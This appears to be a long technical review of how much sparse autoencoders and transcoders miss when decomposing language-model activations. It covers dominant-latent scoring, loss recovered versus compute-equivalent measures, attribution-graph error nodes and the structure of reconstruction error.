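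This test included only latents that fired in at least 80 passages, so that each had enough examples. The search typically covered 50 batches of 32 passages, each 16 tokens long, so a latent had to fire in about 5% of passages. This excludes the rare latents that make up most of many dictionaries. The test therefore compares the most dominant latents with others that also fire fairly often, not with the kind that dominates the plain average in the worked example.

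On average, the most dominant quarter scored 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The difference is statistically significant across dictionaries, but only 65% of the dictionaries showed it at all. The results also varied with the type of dictionary:

| Type of dictionary | Accuracy in the most dominant quarter (%) | Difference from the rest (points) | Median L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | −5.9 | 49 |
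| TopK | 59.2 | −5.1 | 100 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | −4.0 | 50 |
| P-anneal | 67.1 | −3.2 | 292 |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5 | −1.1 | 354 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | +1.1 | 682 |
| Gated | 60.8 | +1.7 | 1,383 |

BatchTopK sets the number of active latents per batch of tokens instead of per token, Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one, and P-anneal changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training. The difference was not significant for JumpReLU or Gated. Zhang and Wang suggest this may be because these dictionaries were barely sparse. The median Gated dictionary had more latents active on a token than the activation vector has entries, which divides dominance among many latents.

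They have some evidence for this. When they trained dictionaries on artificial activations built from 128 known concepts, with sparsity controlled, the dominant latents of all 15 JumpReLU dictionaries were significantly worse at separating concepts. But the same was true of only 3 of 15 Gated dictionaries. When they grouped the real dictionaries by L0, at least half in every group had the deficit, including the group with the most active latents. High L0 is therefore at best a partial explanation.

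Whether dominant latents score lower than the rest also depends on the base model. They scored 6.3 points lower in the benchmark's dictionaries for Pythia-160M, but 2.7 points higher in the dictionaries that Zhang and Wang trained on GPT-2 small. They scored lower in 75% of the dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those for the larger Qwen3 models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which is no more than one would expect if there were no real difference.

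### How robust is the difference?

To check whether dominant latents score lower simply because they fire more often, Zhang and Wang paired each one with a less dominant latent of similar frequency. The dominant latents still scored 2.0 to 2.5 points lower, depending on how close the match had to be. They also tested whether asking for short descriptions put latents with more complicated behaviour at a disadvantage. Longer descriptions raised accuracy slightly for all latents, but the gap on 28 dictionaries was 4.5 points with a 15-word instruction and 4.8 points with a 60-word one.

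The size of the gap is much less stable than its direction. On six dictionaries, Zhang and Wang had Mistral-7B and GPT-5.6 Sol write and judge the descriptions in all four combinations. The dominant quarter scored lower on average in every combination, by 3.3 to 18.8 points. These six dictionaries aren't typical, since the gap was already 11.3 points with Mistral-7B in both roles.

The choice of test matters even more. Zhang and Wang took two dictionaries with large gaps in the ranking test, 11.8 and 9.5 points, and scored the same latents with yes-or-no questions about marked tokens. The gaps disappeared, and the dominant latents scored 0.1 and 0.4 points higher than the rest. The descriptions seem to have predicted whether a latent fires about equally well for both groups, but how strongly it fires less well for the dominant latents. Two dictionaries are too few to generalise from, but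 they suggest that weighting by dominance might make little difference to the detection scores that many studies report.

Zhang and Wang argue that ranking is the better test, and support this with 80 artificial latents whose correct descriptions they knew. For each latent, they wrote a second description that swapped the strong and medium cases. The correct description scored higher for all 80 latents under ranking, for 67 under predicting activation levels, and for at most 22 under the yes-or-no methods. The low yes-or-no result is expected because the latent fires in the same places according to both descriptions. The experiment shows that ranking detects errors about strength, but doesn't establish that such errors matter for every use of a dictionary.

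### Latents that write the same direction

An average can also count the same thing more than once. Zhang and Wang treated two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. In the median dictionary, dominant latents had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

Some of these pairs fire in different contexts but write much the same thing, a pattern Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "my" and "whose". In a sample of text they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74. To test whether the directions affect the model in the same way, Zhang and Wang added each one to the model's activations at the end of 18 short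 prompts, such as "The proposal's central". Both directions made "aim" more likely as the next token in most of the prompts, by similar amounts.

Each latent could get a high unit score, because "fires on possessives" is easy to check. The plain average would then count two successes, though the dictionary has captured little more than one direction for the model to use. The descriptions would also cover when each latent fires but not what the two have in common. Sharding differs from absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on some cases and a more specific one fires instead.

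It's less clear how common sharding is. Among pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired in largely separate places, but unrelated latents usually do too, as did 80% of comparison pairs with dissimilar directions. When GPT-5.6 Sol read contexts without being told which pairs were candidates, it consistently identified two varieties of one broader category in 15.8% of the candidate pairs. About half had too little evidence to judge. The clear examples show that sharding happens, but not that it accounts for much of the redundancy.

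### The measured gap is small

The gap of 2.3 points is much smaller than the one in the worked example. To compare them, we can rescale the ranking scores so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 1. The dominant quarter then scores 0.54 and the rest 0.57, a difference of about 0.03, compared with 0.40 in the worked example. Even the largest gap that Zhang and Wang list for a single dictionary, 19.6 points, is only 0.24 on this scale.

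Suppose the ten frequent latents in the worked example get the measured score of 0.54 and the others get 0.57. The plain average is 0.57, and weighting by contribution lowers it only to 0.55. Counting the 30 units of error as zero lowers it further, to 0.39. With scores like these, almost all of the drop comes from the error, which a dominance-weighted average would still leave out.

The weighting problem may still matter, because the average over a quarter of a dictionary can hide a few bad latents. If all the latents in the worked example entered the ranking test, the most dominant quarter would be the ten frequent ones and 240 rare ones. Its average would be 0.934, which is 0.016 below the average of the rest, although the ten frequent latents supply more than half of what the dictionary reproduces. The measured gap is therefore compatible with serious problems in a few of the most dominant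 latents. Zhang and Wang recommend checking dominant latents separately before using a dictionary to trace a model's computation. This is sensible, particularly for TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries, but the check would need to examine the top few latents individually. The error would also need to be measured separately, because no weighting of unit scores can measure it.

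## How much of a model's behaviour survives when only the dictionary is kept?

The most direct way to measure how much the reconstruction error matters is to run the model with the dictionary's output in place of the real activation, which leaves the error out. If the model predicts text almost as well as before, the error contributed little to its performance.

### Why loss recovered looks so high

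Papers usually report the result as loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{dict}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here L_clean is the loss of the unmodified model, L_dict is the loss when the dictionary's output replaces the activation, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace it. A dictionary scores 100% if it leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if it raises the loss as much as the zeros do.

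Suppose a model's loss is 3.0, and it rises to 3.2 when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activations and to 10.0 when zeros replace them. Loss recovered is then 6.8/7.0, or 97%. The figure is high mainly because zeros raise the loss so much, and Bricken's team gave the same warning about its own scores of 79% and 94.5%. The problem is worse in the residual stream, where zeros erase everything the model has computed about the text up to that layer. Gao and colleagues point out that even a dictionary that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can get a high score there.

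The rise from 3.0 to 3.2 looks much larger when we ask how much training it undoes. A language model's loss falls slowly as developers spend more compute on training, roughly following a power law. If the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, then a loss of 3.2 instead of 3.0 corresponds to dividing the compute by

$$\left(\frac{3.2}{3.0}\right)^{1/0.05} = 1.067^{20} \approx 3.6$$

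So the model with the dictionary in it predicts text about as well as a model trained with 28% of the compute. The same calculation for other losses shows how little of this is visible in loss recovered:

| Loss with the dictionary | Loss recovered | Training compute for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.02 | 99.7% | 88% |
| 3.2 | 97.1% | 28% |
| 3.5 | 92.9% | 4.6% |
| 3.7 | 90.0% | 1.5% |

The last column depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.1, the factor of 3.6 would be only 1.9, so a real comparison needs the loss and compute of real models.

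### Measuring the damage in training compute

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed this compute equivalent and reported it for their largest dictionary, which has 16 million latents. When they put its reconstruction into GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model, the loss was what would be expected from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Loss recovered for the same dictionary was 98.2%, so the missing 1.8% corresponds to a 90% reduction in pretraining compute.

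The dictionary was reasonably well trained. It had learned from 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of its latents were dead. The swap also affected only one point in the model. GPT-4 is an old model and dictionary training has improved since, but it's hard to say how far the 10% has risen because few later papers report the measure.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compares simplified versions of a model with earlier points in the model's own training. Its method splits the weight matrices into many simple pieces, instead of using a dictionary, and tries to run the model on each token with only the pieces that token needs. The researchers had trained the model themselves, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters, so they could look up when in training it had reached any given loss. The full model had a loss of 2.71. A version with a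 loss of 2.72 matched the model at 82% of its training, one with 2.84 matched it at 27%, and one with 3.02 at 8%. The power law above would give 39% for a loss of 2.84 and 11% for 3.02, so the example was too generous for this model.

The two compute measures differ slightly. Gao and colleagues compare the damaged model with another model trained to a similar loss, while Bushnaq and colleagues compare it with a partly trained version of itself. A partly trained large model is often worse than a smaller one designed for the same amount of compute, so the two measures could give different percentages for the same damage. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that comparing percentages between models assumes that both used their compute with similar efficiency.

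Equal loss also doesn't mean equal abilities. A model trained with a tenth of the compute never learned certain things, while a model with a dictionary inserted learned them but loses some when its activations pass through the dictionary, so the two could make quite different mistakes. The compute equivalent is still a better guide than loss recovered because its baseline is a working language model instead of a broken one.

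### Replacing every MLP

Swapping one activation leaves the rest of the model to work normally. To follow a computation from the prompt to the answer in terms of latents, researchers need dictionaries throughout the model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built such a replacement model with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but can write to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

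$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of latent activations at layer ℓ′ and $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ contains the directions that those latents write at layer ℓ.

Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, of which 88 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. When it replaced all the MLPs at once, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. Matches were less frequent with ordinary per-layer transcoders, and also with the model's own neurons when weak activations were set to zero. But Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, later got better predictions from lightly tuned neurons than from transcoders.

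The 50% from *Circuit Tracing* is still the usual figure, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives it as the share of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text. But Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out the boring ones. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

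### Why errors grow from layer to layer

An error of only 11.5% changes half the answers partly because every replaced MLP adds its own error to the residual stream, which carries it to all later layers. The attention sublayers also read the altered stream and may bring in the wrong information from earlier tokens. The transcoder's encoder was trained only on activations from the original model, so it may add a larger error on altered activations than it did in tests.

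Replacing all of a model's MLPs can often change its top token even if each replacement alone rarely does. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs. If each replacement left the top token unchanged 96% of the time, independently of the others, the top token would stay the same through all 17 in 50% of cases (0.96¹⁷). This is a rough estimate, because real errors aren't independent and the latents of a cross-layer transcoder serve several layers at once.

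Bushnaq and colleagues measured how the damage grows as more layers are replaced, using ordinary transcoders on their four-layer model. They trained each transcoder separately to preserve the model's predictions while the other MLPs stayed in place. Replacing one MLP raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on average, depending on how many latents could be active. Replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. Four times the single-layer damage would be 0.52 to 0.76, so most of the increase comes from adding up the single-layer errors, and the rest comes from the errors affecting one another. By the same team's compute figures, a rise of 0.13 is equivalent to cutting the model's training compute to 27%, and a rise of 0.56 is equivalent to cutting it to well below 8%.

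Training the transcoders together reduces the damage, but the low loss of the whole set makes each one look like a better approximation of its own layer than it is. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained all four on inputs that already contained the earlier transcoders' errors, the loss rose by as little as 0.32. When they gave the same transcoders the original model's clean activations, which should have made the job easier, the loss rose by 1.6 to 2.2. The transcoders had evidently learned to correct one another's errors as well as to imitate the MLPs.

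Errors don't always behave like this. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to approximate how further training for reasoning changed a model's MLPs. The damage to the model's predictions grew steadily with the number of layers replaced. This suggests that later transcoders weren't relying on compensating for earlier ones. However, these transcoders have an easier task than those that must reproduce an MLP's whole output, because they only have to supply a change to it.

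### Error nodes

Because the replacement model often gives a different answer, Ameisen and colleagues mostly study a corrected version of it, the local replacement model. For a given prompt, they compute the difference between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction, and add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps at their values in the original model. The corrected model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt.

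The local replacement model's exact match with the original doesn't measure coverage, because the match would be just as exact if the transcoder reproduced nothing and the correction supplied everything. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* explains that the corrections are specific to one input, so the local replacement model isn't equivalent to the original on any other.

It is meant to show how the latents influence one another. With attention and normalisation held fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. An attribution graph draws these contributions as edges between four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens (the vectors the model starts from), the active latents, the possible next tokens, and the errors. Each error node stands for the correction at one layer and token. It has edges to later nodes but no incoming edges,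 because the dictionary does not explain where the error came from.

Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. To compute them, one ignores the signs of the edges and rescales the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these rescaled edges, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of every node on every other. A counts direct edges, A² counts paths of two edges, and so on, with the strength of a path being the product of its edges.

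Consider a graph with one embedding, two latents and two error nodes:

| Receiving node | Edges coming in | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | latent 2: 3; latent 1: 1; late error: −1 | 0.6; 0.2; 0.2 |
| Latent 2 | latent 1: 2; early error: 2 | 0.5; 0.5 |
| Latent 1 | embedding: 4 | 1 |

Latent 2 has an influence of 0.6 on the next token. Latent 1 has an influence of 0.2 directly and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 through latent 2, for a total of 0.5. The embedding acts only through latent 1, so its influence is also 0.5. The early error has an influence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the late error has 0.2.

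The replacement score is the share of influence that runs all the way from the embeddings to the next token without starting at an error. Here it is 0.5. The completeness score asks instead what share of each node's input comes from something other than an error, and averages the answers with each node weighted by its influence. The next token has a weight of 1 and gets 80% of its input from latents. Latent 2 has a weight of 0.6 and gets 50%, and latent 1 has a weight of 0.5 and gets 100% from the embedding. Completeness is therefore

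$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1}{1 + 0.6 + 0.5} = \frac{1.6}{2.1} = 0.76$$

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it counts each step that the latents explain, even if an earlier step on the same path starts from an error. The difference grows with the length of the path. In a single chain where every node gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error, completeness is 0.8 at any length, while the replacement score falls to about 0.51 (0.8³) after three steps and 0.33 (0.8⁵) after five.

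### Reported scores

For a graph that explains why the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues list these scores:

| Dictionary (10 million latents) | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs have almost equal completeness scores (0.80 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for per-layer ones), so the cross-layer transcoder's advantage in this example seems to come more from shorter paths than from smaller errors. On a different example prompt, the average path from the embeddings to the next token had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If we treat each graph as a simple chain, raising its completeness to the power of its path length gives 0.60 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.40 for per-layer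 ones, close to the reported replacement scores. The paths are shorter because one cross-layer latent can replace a series of similar latents that carry a concept from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the original model may actually go through those steps, in which case the shorter graph would be easier to read but less accurate.

People rarely read the whole graph, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. They prune it to the nodes with the most influence and count what they removed as error. In one example, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept by the default setting, and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

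Scores from different projects are hard to compare. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These scores are higher than the 18-layer model's, even though the library's transcoders explain only 70% to 80% of the variance and so appear to be less accurate than that model's transcoder. The difference in models or in prompts could account for the higher scores. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, uses the same names for scores that count only influence from latents that a user has put into groups, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). A low score there may just mean that the user grouped few latents.

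In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) used both scores to compare three kinds of SAE on conversations. The usual per-token SAE reconstructs the activation on each token. A turn-averaged SAE reconstructs only the average activation over one speaker's turn, so its graphs need far fewer nodes. In a nested SAE, half of the latents learn to reconstruct the averages, and the full set reconstructs the activation on each token.

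The graphs covered 300 conversations of two, four or six turns with Qwen2.5 7B. The nested SAE had the highest completeness and replacement scores at every length, followed by the per-token SAE and then the turn-averaged one. But in a separate single-layer test, the nested SAE was slightly worse than the per-token one at reconstructing individual tokens, with a normalised error of 0.167 against 0.162. So a dictionary with a larger reconstruction error can still leave less of a graph's influence to error nodes, at least when the nodes represent whole turns.

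Both scores also rose with the length of the conversation. Der and colleagues have not yet investigated why, but they mention the possibility that longer conversations spread the computation over more latents. A comparison between dictionaries therefore needs conversations of equal length and SAEs at the same layers. These graphs had SAEs at only four layers, so a path could meet errors at four depths, compared with 17 in the 18-layer model.

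The completeness and replacement scores don't fall when an attribution graph fails to explain attention. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because it attends to the word that followed the first "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's larger model in the study, showed only that "Sally" in the prompt led to "Sally" in the output. It didn't show why the model attended to that word, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. Fixed attention patterns aren't error nodes, so leaving them unexplained lowers neither score.

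### Average text and particular tasks

Loss recovered, compute equivalents and agreement rates are all averages over a collection of text, so a failure on a rare task barely affects them. Suppose a task makes up one token in a thousand, and on those tokens the dictionary cuts the probability of the right answer to a twentieth of its original value. The loss on those tokens rises by 3.0, which would ruin the model's performance on the task, but the average loss rises by only 0.003, and the loss recovered in the first example falls from 97.14% to 97.10%.

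The choice of test text can raise or lower the measured agreement. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement model for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. The test prompts came from the narrow tasks under study, whereas the 50% in *Circuit Tracing* was measured on varied text without the easy tokens. The models and transcoders also differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the prompts. The 98.7% supports using that replacement model for those tasks but gives little reason to expect similar agreement elsewhere.

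A dictionary also does worse on text unlike its training data. Der and colleagues trained some SAEs only on the assistant's side of conversations and tested them on both sides. At one late layer, the normalised error was 0.088 on the assistant's turns and 0.272 on the user's. Training on both sides reduced the error on the user's turns to 0.101. Gao and colleagues raised a similar concern about length, because all their experiments used 64-token passages, which may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

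The error term sometimes contains information a task needs, even when the latents look relevant to that task. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a translation test with transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. For some prompts, the researchers could remove essentially all of the most active latents without changing the model's output, which they attribute at least partly to information in the error term. If the experiment removes latents but keeps the error, the model can still use whatever information the error contains.

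In the clearest failure that Ameisen and colleagues report, a prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware that searches for passwords, with the request disguised by scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused. In the attribution graph, latents related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This didn't surprise them, because the prompt was so unlike the text that the transcoder normally processes. Such prompts are rare in the collections used to compute average scores, so the averages would hardly change even if the transcoder failed on all of them.

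## What is in the part that dictionaries miss, and can it be recovered?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the disguised malware request, the error nodes probably stood for something the model was using, but the dictionary gave no way to interpret it. Such an error could arise because the dictionary has no latent for a concept, because it activates the right latents by the wrong amounts, or because the activation contains something that a short sum of directions can't express. The cause matters because adding latents would help with missing concepts but might do little about the other two problems.

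### Does the error act like noise?

If the error were noise, it should affect the model no more than a random change of the same size. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested this on GPT-2 small with 2 million tokens. Gurnee replaced the activations at one layer of the residual stream at a time, first with an SAE's reconstructions and then with random points as far from the true activations. The average KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high for the reconstructions as for the random points, depending on the layer. When Gurnee changed only one token's activations, the divergence on that token was still more than twice as high, so the gap didn't come from errors building up along the passage. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

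Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic mistakes, in which case reducing the reconstruction error further might not make them more faithful. One commenter on the post argued that the result could equally be good news. Later layers read the residual stream along particular directions. The stream in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a random change typically shifts each reading by only 1/√768, or 3.6%, of the change's length. If the model filters out such small shifts as interference, a random change has almost no effect, even though an error of the same size along a few directions that the model reads can have a large one. Gurnee answered that nearly every reconstruction should then do more harm than a random change of the same size, but many did about as much and others did far more.

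Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, thought the comparison was unfair because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while Gurnee's random points were spread evenly over all directions. They generated random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference between two of them as the direction of change. At layer 6, the SAE errors had nearly the same effect as this baseline. At other layers the match varied, and Lee and Heimersheim could not explain why.

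An SAE's error therefore does roughly as much damage as a typical difference between two of the model's own activations. The error is less mysterious than Gurnee's result suggested, but it is not harmless, because the model uses such differences to tell texts apart. Latents may also miss some of the structure in activations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that the model responds differently to real activations than to artificial ones made by simply adding latents together.

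### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself, which they call dark matter. They computed it for 329 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. On 150,000 of these they fitted the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation (plus a constant),

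$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx$$

and they tested it on the rest. The prediction accounted for 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. Their summary figure is about half.

This is surprising because the encoder's thresholds make the error a complicated function of the activation. Latents missing from the dictionary would explain the result. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, each standing for one concept, and the dictionary has perfect latents for only the first two. On the activation (2, 0, 5) the error is (0, 0, 5), and on (0, 4, 1) it is (0, 0, 1). A matrix that keeps the third coordinate and sets the others to zero predicts the error perfectly. Now suppose the dictionary has all three latents, but the third fires only when its coordinate exceeds 2. The error in that coordinate is then 0 when the coordinate is 0, 1 when it is 1, and 0 again when it is 5, and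 no straight line fits those three points.

So the predictable half is probably mostly concepts that have no latent yet. Predicting it isn't the same as understanding it, since a matrix that just copied x would predict the whole activation without explaining any of it. The matrix B mixes all the coordinates at once and doesn't identify any individual concept.

Engels and colleagues also found that B does more than correct reconstructions for being too small. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but a pure length correction would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The similarity was around 0.5.

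The size of the error was even easier to predict than the error itself. In most layers, a single weighted sum of the activation's coordinates accounted for roughly 80% to 95% of the token-to-token variation in the error's squared length, though it did worse in the first and last few layers. The paper's summary describes this as predicting over 90% of the error's norm. That percentage measures how well one can predict which tokens the dictionary will reconstruct badly, not how much of the error can be recovered.

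Missing concepts would explain this result too. Suppose two concepts without latents have directions at right angles, and their strengths are 2 and 3 whenever they occur. The squared length of the error is 4 when only the weaker concept is present, 9 when only the stronger one is, and 13 when both are. A weighted sum that multiplies the amount along the weaker concept's direction by 2 and the amount along the stronger one's by 3 also gives 4, 9 and 13. Real concepts vary in strength and aren't exactly at right angles, so the match wouldn't be exact.

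### Why larger dictionaries fail on the same tokens

Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries of different widths for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, all with an L0 of about 60, and found that the tokens a smaller dictionary reconstructs worst are mostly still the worst for a larger one. Multiplying the smaller dictionary's squared error on each token by a constant predicts the larger one's well. Gurnee had noticed something similar across layers of GPT-2, where some tokens were hard for several SAEs to reconstruct, regardless of how common the tokens were.

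To find out why, Engels and colleagues split each error into the linear part that B predicts and the nonlinear remainder. As the dictionary got wider, the linear part shrank on most tokens and the nonlinear part hardly changed. Suppose a dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, 15% linear and 15% nonlinear. A wider one might leave 24%, with the linear part down to 9% and the nonlinear part still 15%. If the pattern continues, widening the dictionary at the same L0 can't reduce the unexplained variance below 15%.

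As dictionaries got wider, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers that had the most dictionaries to compare. It fell somewhat in other layers, where fewer dictionaries were available. It also fell when more latents could be active on each token, but reducing it this way makes the description less sparse.

The linear and nonlinear parts of the error seem to differ in kind, but the evidence for this is weaker. Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear errors of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary and another on its nonlinear errors. The SAE for nonlinear errors left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents scored about 5 points lower when a language model judged their descriptions. The size of the nonlinear part was also harder to predict from the activation. These differences suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer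 concepts that new latents could represent, but differences of 5 points don't show that it contains none.

They propose that the nonlinear part comes mostly from the dictionary, which activates its latents by slightly wrong amounts. They tested the method on artificial activations made from an SAE's reconstructions, so they knew the true latents. When they added noise to the dictionary's output, the nonlinear part correlated with the amount of noise at 0.90. But when they built the activations from random directions instead, the method gave misleading results even without noise. The explanation therefore depends on the model's real concepts being arranged much like the latents that SAEs find.

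The nonlinear part of the error affects the model's performance, whatever its source. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

### What the error contributes to one task

*What is the functional role of SAE errors* examines these errors in a grammar task in Gemma 2 2B. After "The girls that the assistants hate", the model has to choose a verb that agrees with "girls". The researchers scored performance so that 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the model with every node fixed at its average value. When they replaced the residual stream's errors on the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers, the score fell to 0.13. Restoring the correct values of the top 25 latents at layers 18 and 19 raised the score to between 0.75 and 0.85.

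The model apparently needed the errors to compute latents that the dictionaries do contain. The researchers suggest that a concept may build up over several layers, and that SAEs pick it up only when it is complete. A reader proposed instead that removing the errors leaves the activations in an unfamiliar state, so later MLPs malfunction. That explanation doesn't fit very well with the finding that copying in the errors from a sentence with the other verb form pushed the model towards that form. The errors therefore seem to contain information about the particular sentence. Nobody has yet tested whether that information is in the linear or the nonlinear part of the errors.

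### Missing London boroughs

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active per token.

Claude could list all the boroughs of London when asked, and could name many individual streets in some areas. The largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, which left about 13 without one. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, read this as a sign that the model contains many more concepts than the dictionary found. Broader latents for London and for place names may together preserve some information about a missing borough in the reconstruction, but someone searching the dictionary for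 that borough wouldn't find it.

Which concepts get a latent depends largely on how often they occur. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain this with a simple model. Suppose that every concept is either present at full strength or absent, and that its direction is at right angles to all the others. Without a latent, a concept costs the dictionary a loss of 1 each time it occurs. With one, it costs only the sparsity penalty λ. A latent for concept i therefore lowers the average loss by

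$$p_i(1 - \lambda)$$

where $p_i$ is how often the concept occurs. Training does best by giving its N latents to the N most common concepts. Templeton and colleagues found roughly this order in practice for groups of concepts such as cities, foods and chemical elements.

The same model gives the dictionary size that a rare concept needs. If the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, then a dictionary that reaches down to frequency p needs a number of latents proportional to

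$$p^{-1/(1+\alpha)}$$

When α is close to 0, as it is for word frequencies, a concept that is ten times rarer needs a dictionary ten times larger. When α is 0.5, the dictionary needs to be 4.6 times larger. The formula doesn't include importance. A dictionary is likely to leave out a concept that is rare in the training text, even if it is the one the researcher cares about.

### Wider dictionaries

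Many of the latents added to recover the missing part never fire. In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, 35% of the 4 million latents and 65% of the 34 million were dead. Gao and colleagues put the number of live latents in the largest dictionary at 12 million. A dictionary about eight times as large therefore had only four to five times as many live latents. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents.

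A wider dictionary also may not keep the latents found in a smaller one. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* searches the 34-million-latent dictionary for 22 safety-relevant latents from the 1-million-latent one and finds related versions of only 7. This is one reader's informal count, so it is weak evidence.

Michaud and colleagues describe another way for width to go to waste. Some concepts may be continuous, like a position on a circle. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with more and more latents, each responsible for a shorter arc, and every latent it uses there is one fewer for rare concepts. Suppose n latents reduce the loss on such a concept to $n^{-\beta}$. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts that a dictionary of N latents discovers grows only as

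$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary with ten times as many latents captures 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation, a single continuous concept took up most of the latents, and a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million concepts.

It's unclear whether this happens in real models, because nobody knows their α or β. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in their distance from the centre as well as their position around it, SAEs soon stopped gaining from extra latents. The researchers suggest that real concepts may be like this, in which case the problem would be minor.

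Wider dictionaries therefore reduce the predictable part of the error, but with diminishing returns. Engels and colleagues extrapolated from the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries and predicted that some linear error would remain even at very large widths.

### Stronger encoders

A dictionary has to learn good directions and also identify which of them are active on each token. A standard encoder computes each latent separately, so no latent's activation can depend on which others turned out to be active. Suppose N concepts share a space with fewer than N dimensions, and two or more can occur together. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that such an encoder can't get all the combinations right, even when the activation contains enough information to identify every active concept. The N values the encoder computes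 before thresholding can vary in only as many independent ways as the space has dimensions, and thresholding them one by one doesn't fully make up for that.

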